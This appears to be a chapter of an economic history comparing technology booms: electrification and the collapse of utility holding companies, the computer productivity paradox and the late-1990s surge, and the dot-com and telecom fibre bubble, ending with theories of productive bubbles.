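In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), the economic historian Alexander Field agrees that electricity helped factories in the 1920s, but argues that the economy as a whole saw more technological progress in the 1930s. He estimates that total factor productivity outside farming and government grew about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. The later gains came from many sources, including new roads, trucking, chemicals and industrial research laboratories. Bakker and colleagues reject the claim that the 1930s had the century's fastest productivity growth.

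Even if they are right, Field's comparison shows how concentrated the 1920s surge was in manufacturing. By Kendrick's estimates, total factor productivity over the decade rose 76% in manufacturing and 22% in the private economy as a whole. It rose 14% in farming, where only about one farm in ten had electricity by 1930.

### Faster gains near the dams

National averages can hide quick gains in a few places. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) looks for such gains in census records of industries in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines did not reach far, so factories within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant could buy much cheaper electricity. Industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling, had more to gain from this than others. The paper therefore tests whether the productivity gap between these industries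 and others widened more in counties near hydropower.

Hydropower quickly raised labour productivity, giving a power-intensive industry an extra 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. When the same economists ignored location and compared only industries, the gains did not appear until 1930, which matches the familiar long delay. Industries near hydropower were also changing their equipment and mix of jobs within about ten years. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of cheap power and that reorganising factories was easier than David had thought.

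That is strong evidence about power supply, but it doesn't show that old factories were easy to convert. The census tables give totals for each industry in a county, so a gain could come from new factories opening near the dam.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tracks individual factories using reports that 714 cotton mills made to the state of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Because well-run mills may have electrified first, Damron compared the change in each mill after it electrified with the change in mills that did not switch. Labour productivity rose 10% and total factor productivity 9%. Extra machinery and power explain little of these gains, which points to better organisation.

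Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water. This fits David's account, although Damron could not rule out that the fully electric mills were better run to begin with. The records support several explanations for delay. Factories were more likely to electrify if they had more capital or were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, and mills with water wheels switched more slowly than mills with steam engines. Wages rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and about 3.5% for the best-paid women, while the lowest wages did not change.

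The gain Damron estimates would explain little of the national surge in productivity. Motors' share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If each newly electrified factory gained 9%, manufacturing productivity would have risen by only about 2% over the decade, compared with Kendrick's 76%. Cotton mills may have had less to gain than other factories, but even a 30% gain per factory would have raised manufacturing productivity by only 7 or 8%. Most of the surge must therefore have come from factories that already had motors and were learning to use them better, or from causes that had little to do with electricity. David's account depends on the first of these being large, and nobody has measured it directly.

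### The utility holding companies

Power stations and long-distance lines cost far more than most local utilities could raise. Holding companies, which mainly own shares in other companies, raised the money by selling securities to the public. They bought small utilities and joined them into regional networks. David and Wright count this financing among the reasons factories got cheap power.

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, did this on the largest scale. As head of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, he merged small utilities to get enough customers for his big turbines. By the end of the 1920s, his companies operated in more than 30 states and supplied about an eighth of the country's electricity.

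Many of these groups stacked one holding company on top of another, with new debt at each level. Suppose a power company has $100 million of equipment and owes half of that in bonds at 5%. A holding company buys all its shares for $50 million and borrows half the price at 5%. A second holding company buys the first for $25 million and again borrows half. Anyone with just over half of the top company's $12.5 million of shares controls the whole $100 million business. The table shows what is left at each level after interest, in millions of dollars.

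| | Good year | Earnings down 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Power company, before interest | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Power company, after interest | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| First holding company, after interest | 3.25 | 0.45 |
| Second holding company, after interest | 2.63 | −0.17 |

In the good year, the top company's shareholders earn 21% on a business that earns 7%. In the bad year, the top company can't pay its interest, even though the power company still earns well over what it owes.

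By 1932 eight groups controlled almost three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. In 1928 and 1929 Insull had set up two more companies above his existing ones, mainly to stop Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who had been buying up shares, from taking control. In 1930 Insull bought Eaton out for $56 million, borrowing much of it against shares in his utilities. As share prices kept falling, the banks asked for more shares as security, until they held nearly everything the two top companies owned. In April 1932 the banks refused further credit, and both companies failed along with Middle West Utilities, Insull's main holding company outside Chicago.

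Utilities generated only about 14% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, and by 1935 they were generating more than ever. But the holding companies had so much debt that they could not survive even a moderate fall in earnings.

The losses fell mainly on people who owned the holding companies' shares and bonds. Many were small savers, because utilities had sold shares to their customers and employees, often door to door. Insull lost his fortune and fled to Europe, then came back to stand trial for fraud in 1934, and the jury acquitted him. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies with about $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership, and a 1935 law forced most of the surviving groups to break up. The power stations mostly kept running under the local companies, and factories and households kept buying electricity from them.

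## Computers and the missing productivity gains, 1970–2005

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Computing power in the United States grew more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s, according to *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993). But *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998), a survey of proposed explanations, reports that American labour productivity grew only 1.1% a year after 1973, down from 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2% a year.

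The productivity slowdown may have had little to do with computers. It began in the early 1970s, when firms owned few computers, and it affected most rich countries. Solow's remark is more useful as a question about why so much spending on computers did not speed growth up again.

### Output that statisticians missed

A cash machine lets people withdraw money at midnight, but official statistics don't count this convenience as output. If customers then write fewer cheques, the measured output of banks can fall. Zvi Griliches of Harvard pointed out in 1994 that more than 70% of private computer investment had gone into trade, finance and other services, where output is hardest to measure. Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might account for most of the paradox, and cited corrections that would add 2.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in finance, insurance and property between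 1973 and 1987.

Triplett agreed that statisticians measured services badly but doubted that this was enough to explain the missing productivity gains. Better measures don't always show faster growth. One alternative measure of banking showed total factor productivity falling while official labour productivity rose sharply. A cash machine transaction cost about half as much as one with a teller, but customers made about twice as many, so banks saved little.

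A constant error can't explain a slowdown either. If statisticians had missed half a point of growth every year since 1948, growth would still have dropped by just as much in 1973. To explain the drop, the error would have had to grow suddenly.

### Computers that wasted money or took it from rivals

Computers might also have enriched their buyers at other firms' expense. A trader who gets news faster can profit from slower traders without adding anything to national output, and much market research only moves customers from one company to another. But in that case, firms with many computers should have done better than firms with few, and the early studies found little sign that they did. One study of 60 business units found that computers added roughly nothing to output. Another, covering all of American manufacturing, estimated that an extra dollar of information technology returned about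 80 cents.

Those results suggest bad management. Among medical-supply wholesalers, the heaviest users of computers performed either very well or very badly. Triplett cites a failed project at the US tax authority that cost more than $3 billion, and a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion. Still, firms probably would not have kept buying computers for decades if they usually lost money on them. Brynjolfsson also warned that the data behind the early studies were poor.

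### A small part of the capital stock

Oliner and Sichel (1994), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave a simpler explanation in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, that there were not yet enough computers to matter. Computers made up only about 2% of American business capital. The paper used the same growth accounting that explains why early steam engines did so little for Britain.

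*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel's updated paper from 2000, shows how much computers contributed to growth in the first half of the 1990s. The stock of computer hardware grew 17.5% a year, and hardware earned 1.4% of business income. Hardware therefore contributed about 0.25 percentage points (17.5% × 0.014) of the 2.8% annual growth in output. Software and communication equipment contributed about 0.3 points more.

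Even the 1.4% overstates how much better off computers made their owners, because computers lose value quickly. In 1997 a business needed to earn about 68% a year on a personal computer, or $680 on a $1,000 machine. Of that, $300 covered depreciation, $340 covered the fall in computer prices, and only $40 was net return.

The calculation assumes that computers earned the same net return as other equipment. In their 1994 study, Oliner and Sichel also tried higher returns, but these raised computers' contribution only from about 0.2 percentage points to 0.3 or 0.4. The stock of computers was too small for any reasonable return to make a large difference.

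This is the most convincing of the explanations for the period before 1995. It doesn't explain why total factor productivity had slowed, and Oliner and Sichel did not claim that it did. It also implied that the effect of computers would grow as the stock of computers grew. Brynjolfsson reached a similar result with a rougher calculation, and wrote in 1993 that if computers were productive, the gains should soon appear in national output.

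### David's prediction

Paul David's 1990 comparison with electricity also implied that the gains were still to come, in his case because firms would need decades to reorganise around computers, as factories had around electric motors.

David restated the argument ten years later in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Firms needed new skills, forms of organisation and equipment, and some would spend heavily on approaches that failed. David thought a strong recovery in total factor productivity might well follow but was not guaranteed.

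Triplett thought electricity was the wrong comparison for computers because its price had behaved differently. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, whereas electricity did not start getting cheaper until its fourth decade. Mills kept their water wheels for years after electricity arrived, but offices soon threw out their mechanical calculators. Buyers also put computers to their most valuable uses first and added less valuable ones as prices fell, so there is little reason to expect a large delayed gain.

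Triplett was right that computers spread differently from electric power, but an office can replace its calculators with computers within a few years and still organise its work as it did before. David's argument was mainly about the later reorganisation of work, and testing it required data from inside firms.

### What happened inside firms

Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had better data than the earlier researchers. They matched surveys of large companies' computers with the companies' accounts, then estimated how much more a firm produced if it had more computers but the same labour and other capital. *Computers and Economic Growth* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) covered 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992 and found that computers earned more than a normal return.

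Their next study covered 600 large firms from 1987 to 1994. In the draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, the return on computers was two to five times as large when measured from changes over seven years as from changes over one. The pair concluded that firms were also investing in reorganisation, which took years to pay off.

The long-run return may not have come from computers alone. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on computers and earns an extra $500,000 a year, a return of 50%. If it also spent $4 million on retraining staff and redesigning jobs, the return on the whole project is only 10%. The firm's accounts would record the computers as capital but most of the other spending as an ordinary cost.

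The pattern has other possible explanations. Errors in surveys of computers make the results less accurate over one year than over seven. Successful firms may also buy more computers because they can afford them.

The most direct evidence on reorganisation comes from a later paper with Timothy Bresnahan, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), which added a survey of how large firms organised work. Firms that used self-managing teams and let employees make more decisions tended to own more computers, and their computers were associated with larger gains in output than those at firms with more traditional management. Firms chose how to organise themselves, so good managers could account for some of this. But the pattern is what we would expect if David was right, and it may explain why earlier researchers had found mixed results.

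### The surge after 1995

National productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. According to Oliner and Sichel, labour productivity outside farming grew 1.4% a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.6% from 1991 to 1995 and 2.7% from 1996 to 1999. The table breaks down the last increase, about one percentage point, by source.

| Source of faster productivity growth, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Points a year |
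|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and the chips in them | 0.26 |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| Higher total factor productivity growth in all other industries | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Slower improvement in workers' skills | −0.13 |
| Total (after rounding) | 1.05 |

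The first line is the gain from using computers. The same arithmetic that had made computers look unimportant now put hardware's contribution to output growth at about 0.6 percentage points a year instead of 0.25, because hardware grew 36% a year instead of 17.5% and its share of income rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. *What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2001) reports that information technology grew from 9% of business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999.

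The next two lines show the gain from making computers and chips more efficiently, which Oliner and Sichel inferred from prices. Chip prices were falling much faster than the cost of the labour and equipment used to make chips, so chip makers could stay in business only by becoming more efficient. Profit margins at Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from an average of 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, whereas they should have shrunk if a glut had pushed prices down.

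Using computers and making them, including their chips, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the speed-up. Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, got a different answer by assuming that new computers disrupt a firm's work when they arrive. In Kiley's model, buying so many computers at once had reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1980s, and the benefits would come only after the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated the disruption, because mature computer systems also need constant support.

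The 0.32 points from other industries are harder to explain, but retailers and wholesalers probably contributed much of them. The McKinsey Global Institute concluded in 2001 that retail and wholesale trade accounted for about half of the rise in national productivity growth. Walmart, the best-known case, used bar codes and computer links to suppliers to track its stock, but it also built very large stores and supplied them from central warehouses. Its rivals had to copy it or lose customers. McKinsey credited competition and better management more than computers.

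Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that nearly all of the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive stores opening and less productive ones closing. Existing stores improved very little. New factories may have raised productivity in American manufacturing in the same way in the 1920s.

### Greenspan's judgement in 1996

Official figures did not show the productivity surge at first. In autumn 1996, they showed that labour productivity had risen just 0.4% over the previous year. Later revisions raised that figure to 2.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

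This mattered because unemployment was falling, and a substantial minority of the Federal Reserve's policymakers wanted to raise interest rates before wages and prices started rising rapidly. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, believed that computers were already raising productivity and that workers who feared losing their jobs to automation would not push hard for higher pay. He persuaded the committee to hold its rate at 5.25%. Unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997, and inflation excluding food and energy gradually declined.

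Greenspan had noticed that companies were ordering more high-technology equipment, as he recalled in a 2004 speech quoted in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*. He also had a study by two of his staff, *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* (Slifman and Corrado, 1996). Official figures showed labour productivity in private business growing about 1.25% a year since 1973. Productivity at non-financial corporations, which made up two-thirds of private business, had grown 1.75% a year, which implied almost no growth in the remaining third.

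The strangest figures were for unincorporated businesses, such as partnerships and sole traders, whose measured productivity fell for two decades while their profits held up. Slifman and Corrado thought it more likely that statisticians had overstated price increases in services, and so understated output, than that productivity had really fallen. If productivity in the declining service industries had stayed flat, national productivity would have grown nearly half a percentage point faster each year.

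The study supported Greenspan's distrust of the data, but the error it described went back twenty years, so it couldn't show that productivity had recently accelerated. A commentary in The American Prospect argues that correcting such an error wouldn't mean the economy could grow faster than it already is, because statisticians who understate productivity growth understate output growth by the same amount. If official figures show hours growing 1.5% and productivity 1%, measured output grows 2.5%. If productivity is really growing 2%, output is already growing 3.5%.

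That is a fair criticism of how people tell the story, but less so of the decision. Greenspan expected productivity growth to rise and hold down firms' costs, and it did. Later revisions showed that the older figures had been too low. Annual productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 was 0.89% in the data available in 1996, 1.40% in the 2000 data and 1.51% in the 2026 data, according to the FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026). Part of the first revision came from counting software as investment, a different problem from the one Slifman and Corrado had found. Greenspan was right, but partly for reasons nobody at the Federal Reserve could have confirmed at the time. The committee was also less relaxed than the usual story suggests, and raised its rate by a quarter of a point in March 1997.

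### Gordon's case against the computer

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought the surge was narrow and partly temporary. When demand is strong, firms get more work out of their existing staff before they hire, so productivity rises for a while without any new technology. In 1999 Gordon subtracted his estimate of this effect and found that more efficient computer manufacturing explained all of the remaining increase. Revised data weakened this claim by raising the underlying increase to about 0.5 points, of which computer manufacturing explained about 0.3.

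Gordon still defended a narrower version of this argument in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000). He argued that in the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, investment in computers had raised labour productivity, but the underlying growth of total factor productivity had not increased. He also argued that computers mattered less than the great inventions of 1860–1900, such as electric light and motors, because computing power had become cheap so quickly that people were already using it for things they valued little.

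At first the evidence contradicted him. If strong demand had caused the productivity gain, the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession should have ended it. But output per hour rose 2% during 2001, unusually fast for a recession, and kept growing quickly for the next few years.

The upturn in labour productivity growth that began in 1995 then ended. Growth fell from about 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016. The economist Dean Baker asked early on whether the upturn was over, citing growth of 1.5% a year over two and a half years. Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) gives the longer record for total factor productivity.

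| Period | Growth in total factor productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 1.89 |
| 1970–94 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–14 | 0.40 |

On these figures, computers produced one good decade, in which productivity grew at a little over half its rate in the fifty years from 1920. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco showed that the slowdown that followed began before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot fully explain it. He also showed that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily, as one would expect if those industries had used up an unusually large gain.

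Some economists argued that statisticians were missing the value of free online services. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested this in 2017 and found that the output lost to the productivity slowdown was far larger than any plausible value for those services. Productivity growth also had not slowed more in countries where people used the internet more.

Others expected a second wave. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), by David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, argued that it was not, because chips were still improving quickly, and projected productivity growth of about 1.75% a year. Syverson pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed in the mid-1920s, midway through the electric era, before picking up in the 1930s. Productivity growth did not recover in this way in the 2010s. In the short run, Gordon was wrong about how much of the 1990s surge was temporary,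 but his larger claim, that the gains would be briefer and smaller than those from electricity, held up well through the 2010s.

### How David's prediction fared

The productivity surge David predicted came about 25 years after the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but he hadn't said when it would come or how large it would be. The rival explanation, that the stock of computers was still too small to have much effect, also implied a later rise. The timing alone therefore can't show that firms had been slow to reorganise.

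The sources of the surge only partly fit the prediction. About a third of the speed-up came from making computers and chips, whereas David's account of electricity concerned the factories that used motors. Nearly half came from firms having more information technology per worker, which growth accounting can explain by falling prices, with no delay for learning. The 0.32 points from other industries most resemble the gains from reorganised factories in the 1920s, but some of that may have come from strong demand. The best support for David is in the firm-level studies, where computers brought larger gains over longer periods and at firms that organised work differently. Those studies show that reorganisation mattered, but not that it was the main reason national productivity took so long to rise.

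Even David did not recognise the surge as it happened. In January 2000, four years after the surge began, he was still trying to explain weak productivity growth, using official figures that ended in 1996. He reported that even the more optimistic academic economists thought it was too early to say whether the recent improvement would last.

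## The internet and telecoms boom and crash, 1995–2010

Internet and telecommunications shares boomed during the productivity surge of the late 1990s, but the boom ended several years before the surge did. The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, more than doubled between the start of 1999 and 10 March 2000, when it closed at 5,049. It then lost nearly 80% of its value and stayed below its old peak for 15 years, according to a 2025 Reuters commentary, *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble*.

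Some of the money went to companies that sold goods or advertising over the internet, but much more went to the companies that built its networks. Internet companies were worth less than $1.5 trillion at the peak, when they made up almost 10% of an American stock market worth nearly $15 trillion (Carlota Perez, *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, 2009). Telecommunications shares lost about $4 trillion worldwide, and the industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt (Noam, 2006).

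### Many users and little revenue

By 2000 people could use the internet to send email, search for information, bid in auctions and buy books. But most home users connected through a telephone modem at 28,000 bits per second or less. At that speed, a four-megabyte song took about 19 minutes to download, and a 700-megabyte film took more than two days.

Internet companies had little to sell except advertising, subscriptions and goods sent by post. American advertisers spent about $8 billion online in 2000. Online shops took in about $28 billion, less than 1% of retail sales, and spent most of it buying the goods they sold.

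Share prices bore little relation to these sums. Perez reports that the average Nasdaq company traded at more than 200 times its annual earnings. At that price, a company that paid out all its profit would return less than 0.5% a year to its shareholders, so buyers needed either profits to grow enormously or someone else to pay even more for the shares.

### Amazon and eToys

Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995. Its sales grew every year through the crash, while its share price fell 94%, from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001.

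| Year | Amazon's sales ($ billion) | Profit or loss ($ million) | Share price at year end ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.6 | −720 | 76 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | −1,411 | 16 |
| 2001 | 3.1 | −567 | 11 |
| 2002 | 3.9 | −149 | 19 |
| 2003 | 5.3 | 35 | 53 |
| 2009 | 24.5 | 902 | 135 |

People who bought Amazon shares at the peak waited almost ten years to get their money back. Those who bought at the company's initial public offering in 1997 paid $1.50 a share, adjusted for splits, and at the crash's low point their shares were still worth four times that.

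The toy seller eToys is a central example in Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. The chief executive of eToys, Toby Lenk, described online retail as a land grab, in which a company had to claim territory first and worry about everything else later. eToys went public in May 1999 at $20 a share, and its shares closed the first day at about $77. The company was worth nearly $8 billion at that price, more than Toys "R" Us, although it had sold $30 million of toys in the previous year and Toys "R" Us had sold about $11 billion.

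In the year to March 2000, eToys sold $151 million of toys and lost $190 million. It expected to sell at least $210 million in the Christmas quarter of 2000 but sold about $130 million. By then investors would not lend it more money. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2001, after its shares had fallen to 9 cents.

Amazon lost far more money in total than eToys, and its managers also put growth ahead of profit. But it lost 44 cents per dollar of sales in 1999, whereas eToys lost $1.26. Amazon also borrowed about €690 million in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, which gave it cash to survive on when other internet companies could not raise any.

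### Why carriers laid so much fibre

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let American local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets. It also made the old local telephone monopolies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the investment boom from 1997 and argues that legal and technological changes together made demand very hard to forecast.

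The best-known forecast, that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days, was badly wrong, though executives, analysts and officials repeated it. Andrew Odlyzko, the historian of the Railway Mania, was then a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, and his *Internet growth* shows why such growth was impossible. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold each year, so traffic would have grown almost 17-million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Shared among 500 million users, that traffic would average 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night, more than fifty times what most people's modems could carry.

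Traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new. Odlyzko found that it roughly doubled each year otherwise. Actual growth over six years was therefore about 1,600-fold (100 × 2⁴), or about one ten-thousandth of what the popular claim implied.

The claim came from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. Odlyzko later traced one version through a software company's report to a 1998 paper from the US Department of Commerce. UUNET's executives had mostly been describing their own network's capacity rather than traffic on the whole internet. Few people could check the claim. AT&T had published its traffic figures when it was a monopoly, but competing carriers kept theirs secret, as Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Odlyzko had reported the slower growth by 1998, but few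 in the industry paid attention. In late 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 was still telling financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand.

A carrier that believed this had good reason to lay many more fibres than it needed. Digging the trench and buying rights of way cost much more than the glass, so cables held as many as 432 fibres. But about 40 companies had internet backbones, the long-distance lines between cities, and many of these lines followed the same routes.

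Engineers were also increasing how much data each fibre could carry. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light down one fibre, each with its own stream of data. In the mid-1990s the busiest fibres carried 2.5 billion bits per second. By 2002 carriers could buy equipment that sent 80 colours at 10 billion bits per second each, 320 times as much in total. Odlyzko estimated that American backbone traffic averaged about 300 billion bits per second in late 2002, which would have filled less than half of one such fibre.

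Regulation may have contributed to the crash. The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* argues that the Federal Communications Commission caused it by drawing too many firms into the industry and giving them cheap access to existing networks. This argument explains the failure of many local carriers better than it explains the glut of long-distance capacity. Long-distance companies had been competing since the break-up of AT&T in 1984, and they also laid too many cables under the oceans, where American rules on local access didn't apply.

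### Equipment makers that lent to their customers

Carriers paid for most of this with borrowed money. American telecom companies owed about $650 billion in 2001, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. They owed some of it to the companies that sold them equipment, an arrangement called vendor financing.

Suppose a manufacturer spends $60 million making switches and sells them for $100 million to a new carrier that has no cash. The manufacturer lends the carrier the full price and reports $100 million of revenue and $40 million of profit, though no money has come in. If the carrier fails before repaying anything and the manufacturer resells the switches for $15 million, it has lost $45 million in cash and must write off the remaining $85 million of the loan. Its sales figures will also have made demand look stronger than it was, which may have encouraged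 other firms to invest.

Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, extended a total of $8.1 billion of credit to customers (InternetNews, *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*). Its Canadian rival Nortel had credit commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of 2000. Nortel had given $150 million of credit to the carrier NETtel, which went bankrupt that October. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million (eWeek, *Vendor Financing Backfires*).

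Winstar, which sold high-speed internet access to businesses, owed Lucent $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. That was about twice the $340 million Lucent set aside that year for losses on all its customer loans, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). Winstar blamed Lucent for cutting off promised credit and sued it for $10 billion.

### How much of the fibre was in use

People often say that only 3% or 5% of the fibre was in use after the crash. The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. A fibre is "lit" once a carrier has attached equipment to it, but most of a lit fibre's channels may be empty, and each working channel may carry little traffic.

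| What analysts measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fibres that US carriers had lit, 2001 | 35% |
| Average use of active US network capacity, 2001 | 3% |
| Transatlantic cable capacity in use, 2001 | 11.6% |
| Average use of equipped US internet backbone capacity, about 2002 | 5–15% |
| Channels lit, on fibres that carried traffic, about 2002 | 10% |

The first two estimates come from the investment bank Merrill Lynch. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) describes how journalists confused them. The transatlantic figure is from the research firm TeleGeography, quoted in Light Reading's *Huge amounts of cable capacity are unused, but that's business as usual* (2001). The last two appear in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), which also reports TeleGeography's estimate that only 10% of fibres carried any traffic. If so, carriers were using about 1% of the channels their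 fibres could have supported.

Some manufacturers denied that there was a glut, and the head of the industry's trade association warned that some callers would soon get no dial tone, but no general shortage followed. Carriers have to build for peak traffic, and Merrill Lynch estimated that average use in 2002 was 10.7% of capacity. One fibre maker reasoned that if peaks were ten times the average, the networks needed 107% of their capacity. Laser Focus World put internet peaks at only three or four times normal traffic, which implies peak use of about 30 to 45%.

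But the manufacturers' argument had some merit for the equipped part of the network. Average use there had historically been about 15%, so 10.7% was not far below normal. Most of the excess was unlit fibre, which had cost relatively little to add to each trench. The worse mistake was digging so many trenches along the same routes.

### Falling prices and bankruptcies

With so many carriers selling the same thing, lease prices on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70% in two years, according to a TeleGeography study reported by Light Reading. A carrier whose traffic doubled every year would have carried four times as much after two years. At 30% of the old price, its revenue would have risen only 20%, and it would still have had to pay interest on its debts.

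Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was then the largest in American history. The company had hidden its poor results with about $11 billion of accounting fraud, for which its chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, received a 25-year prison sentence. As in the Railway Mania, honest companies suffered too, because they faced the same falling prices.

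The losses spread to suppliers. CNN Money (2001) reported that unsold equipment piled up at Cisco and Nortel, and $1,000 of Nortel shares fell to $72 in a year. JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, was worth $181 billion in the summer of 2000. It later wrote off nearly $50 billion, mostly for companies it had bought at inflated prices with its own shares, and cut its staff by more than half. Noam reports that network companies halved their capital investment and that research in the industry dwindled.

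### When the revenue came, and who earned it

Between 2000 and 2004, American companies sold foreign buyers more than $30 billion of international networks for about $4 billion, according to an OECD estimate that Caslon Analytics cites. At that price, a buyer could charge far less than the builder and still make a profit.

But the companies that eventually earned the most from the internet did not own the long-distance cables. The table shows annual revenue in billions of dollars.

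| Company | Main business | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Online retail | 2.8 | 8.5 | 34.2 |
| Google | Search advertising | 0.02 | 6.1 | 29.3 |
| eBay | Auctions and payments | 0.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Netflix | Film rental | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Google is an unusually clear example of a technology that worked years before the company found a good way to charge for it. It had a good search engine by 2000 but hardly any income. Its revenue rose sharply after 2002, when it began charging advertisers for each click and letting them bid for places beside the search results. GoTo.com had been selling search listings by auction since 1998.

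Video and cloud computing took longer. YouTube launched in 2005, and Netflix, which rented DVDs by post, began streaming in 2007. Amazon began renting out computing power and storage in 2006, but by 2014 this business brought in only $4.6 billion of the company's $89 billion in sales.

Reuters credits fibre from the boom with providing the bandwidth for Netflix and YouTube. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* argues that the internet could be almost free to users because bankrupt companies had left behind nearly free fibre. Cheap long-distance capacity made it easier to give video away, but viewers also needed fast connections at home. In about 2000, only around 3% of American adults had home broadband, and the rest could not receive a film at a useful speed however much fibre ran between cities. Odlyzko predicted in *Internet growth myths* that the fibre glut would last a long time and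 that the "last mile" to the customer would become the main constraint.

Telephone and cable companies spent the next decade upgrading those local connections, and by 2010 more than 60% of adults had home broadband. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) describes carriers starting to use idle long-distance fibre as households signed up. The leftover fibre probably did more to make online video cheaper than to make it arrive sooner.

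### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

Perez argues that speculative bubbles are a normal part of how economies absorb a major technology. In her account, each technological revolution takes fifty or sixty years to spread. During the first two or three decades, which she calls installation, investors back many competing firms, and the early successes attract more money than good projects can use. Speculators start buying shares to resell them rather than for the dividends. This speculation finances infrastructure that cautious investors would refuse to fund, because a network needs wide coverage before it earns much.

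After the market crashes, governments restrain finance, and established companies that invest for the longer term take over from investors who want quick gains. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and growth is steadier. Perez counts five such sequences since 1771, with crashes in 1793, 1847, 1890–93, 1929 and 2000.

The internet fits the first half of Perez's pattern well. The crash came 29 years after the first microprocessor, and speculators concentrated on the new technology, financing a network that other people used later. The internet fits the second half poorly, because governments did not restrain finance after 2000 and a larger credit bubble followed. Perez explains that the public did not demand financial reform because losses were mostly confined to technology shares, the recession was short and the main scandals concerned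 company accounts. She treats the crashes of 2000 and 2007–08 as two parts of one turning point.

That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since either one crash or two can count as the turning point. The wait for deployment also varies. By her dates, the boom after the 1929 crash began only after the Second World War. The timing of productivity gains is another problem for the theory. American factories made their largest gains from electricity before 1929, the productivity surge from computers began before 2000, and growth in total factor productivity was weak in the decade after 2004. Deployment arrived on schedule if it means wide use and large revenue for the surviving companies, but not if it means a broad productivity boom.

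### Janeway's productive bubbles

In *Bitcoins, Unicorns, and Why All Bubbles Aren't Created Equal*, William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist at Cambridge, sorts bubbles by what people speculate on and who provides the money. A bubble in railways leaves behind infrastructure that raises productivity, while a bubble in houses or gold leaves behind little that does. If shareholders provide the money, they bear most of the losses, but if banks provide it, a crash can cut off credit to everyone.

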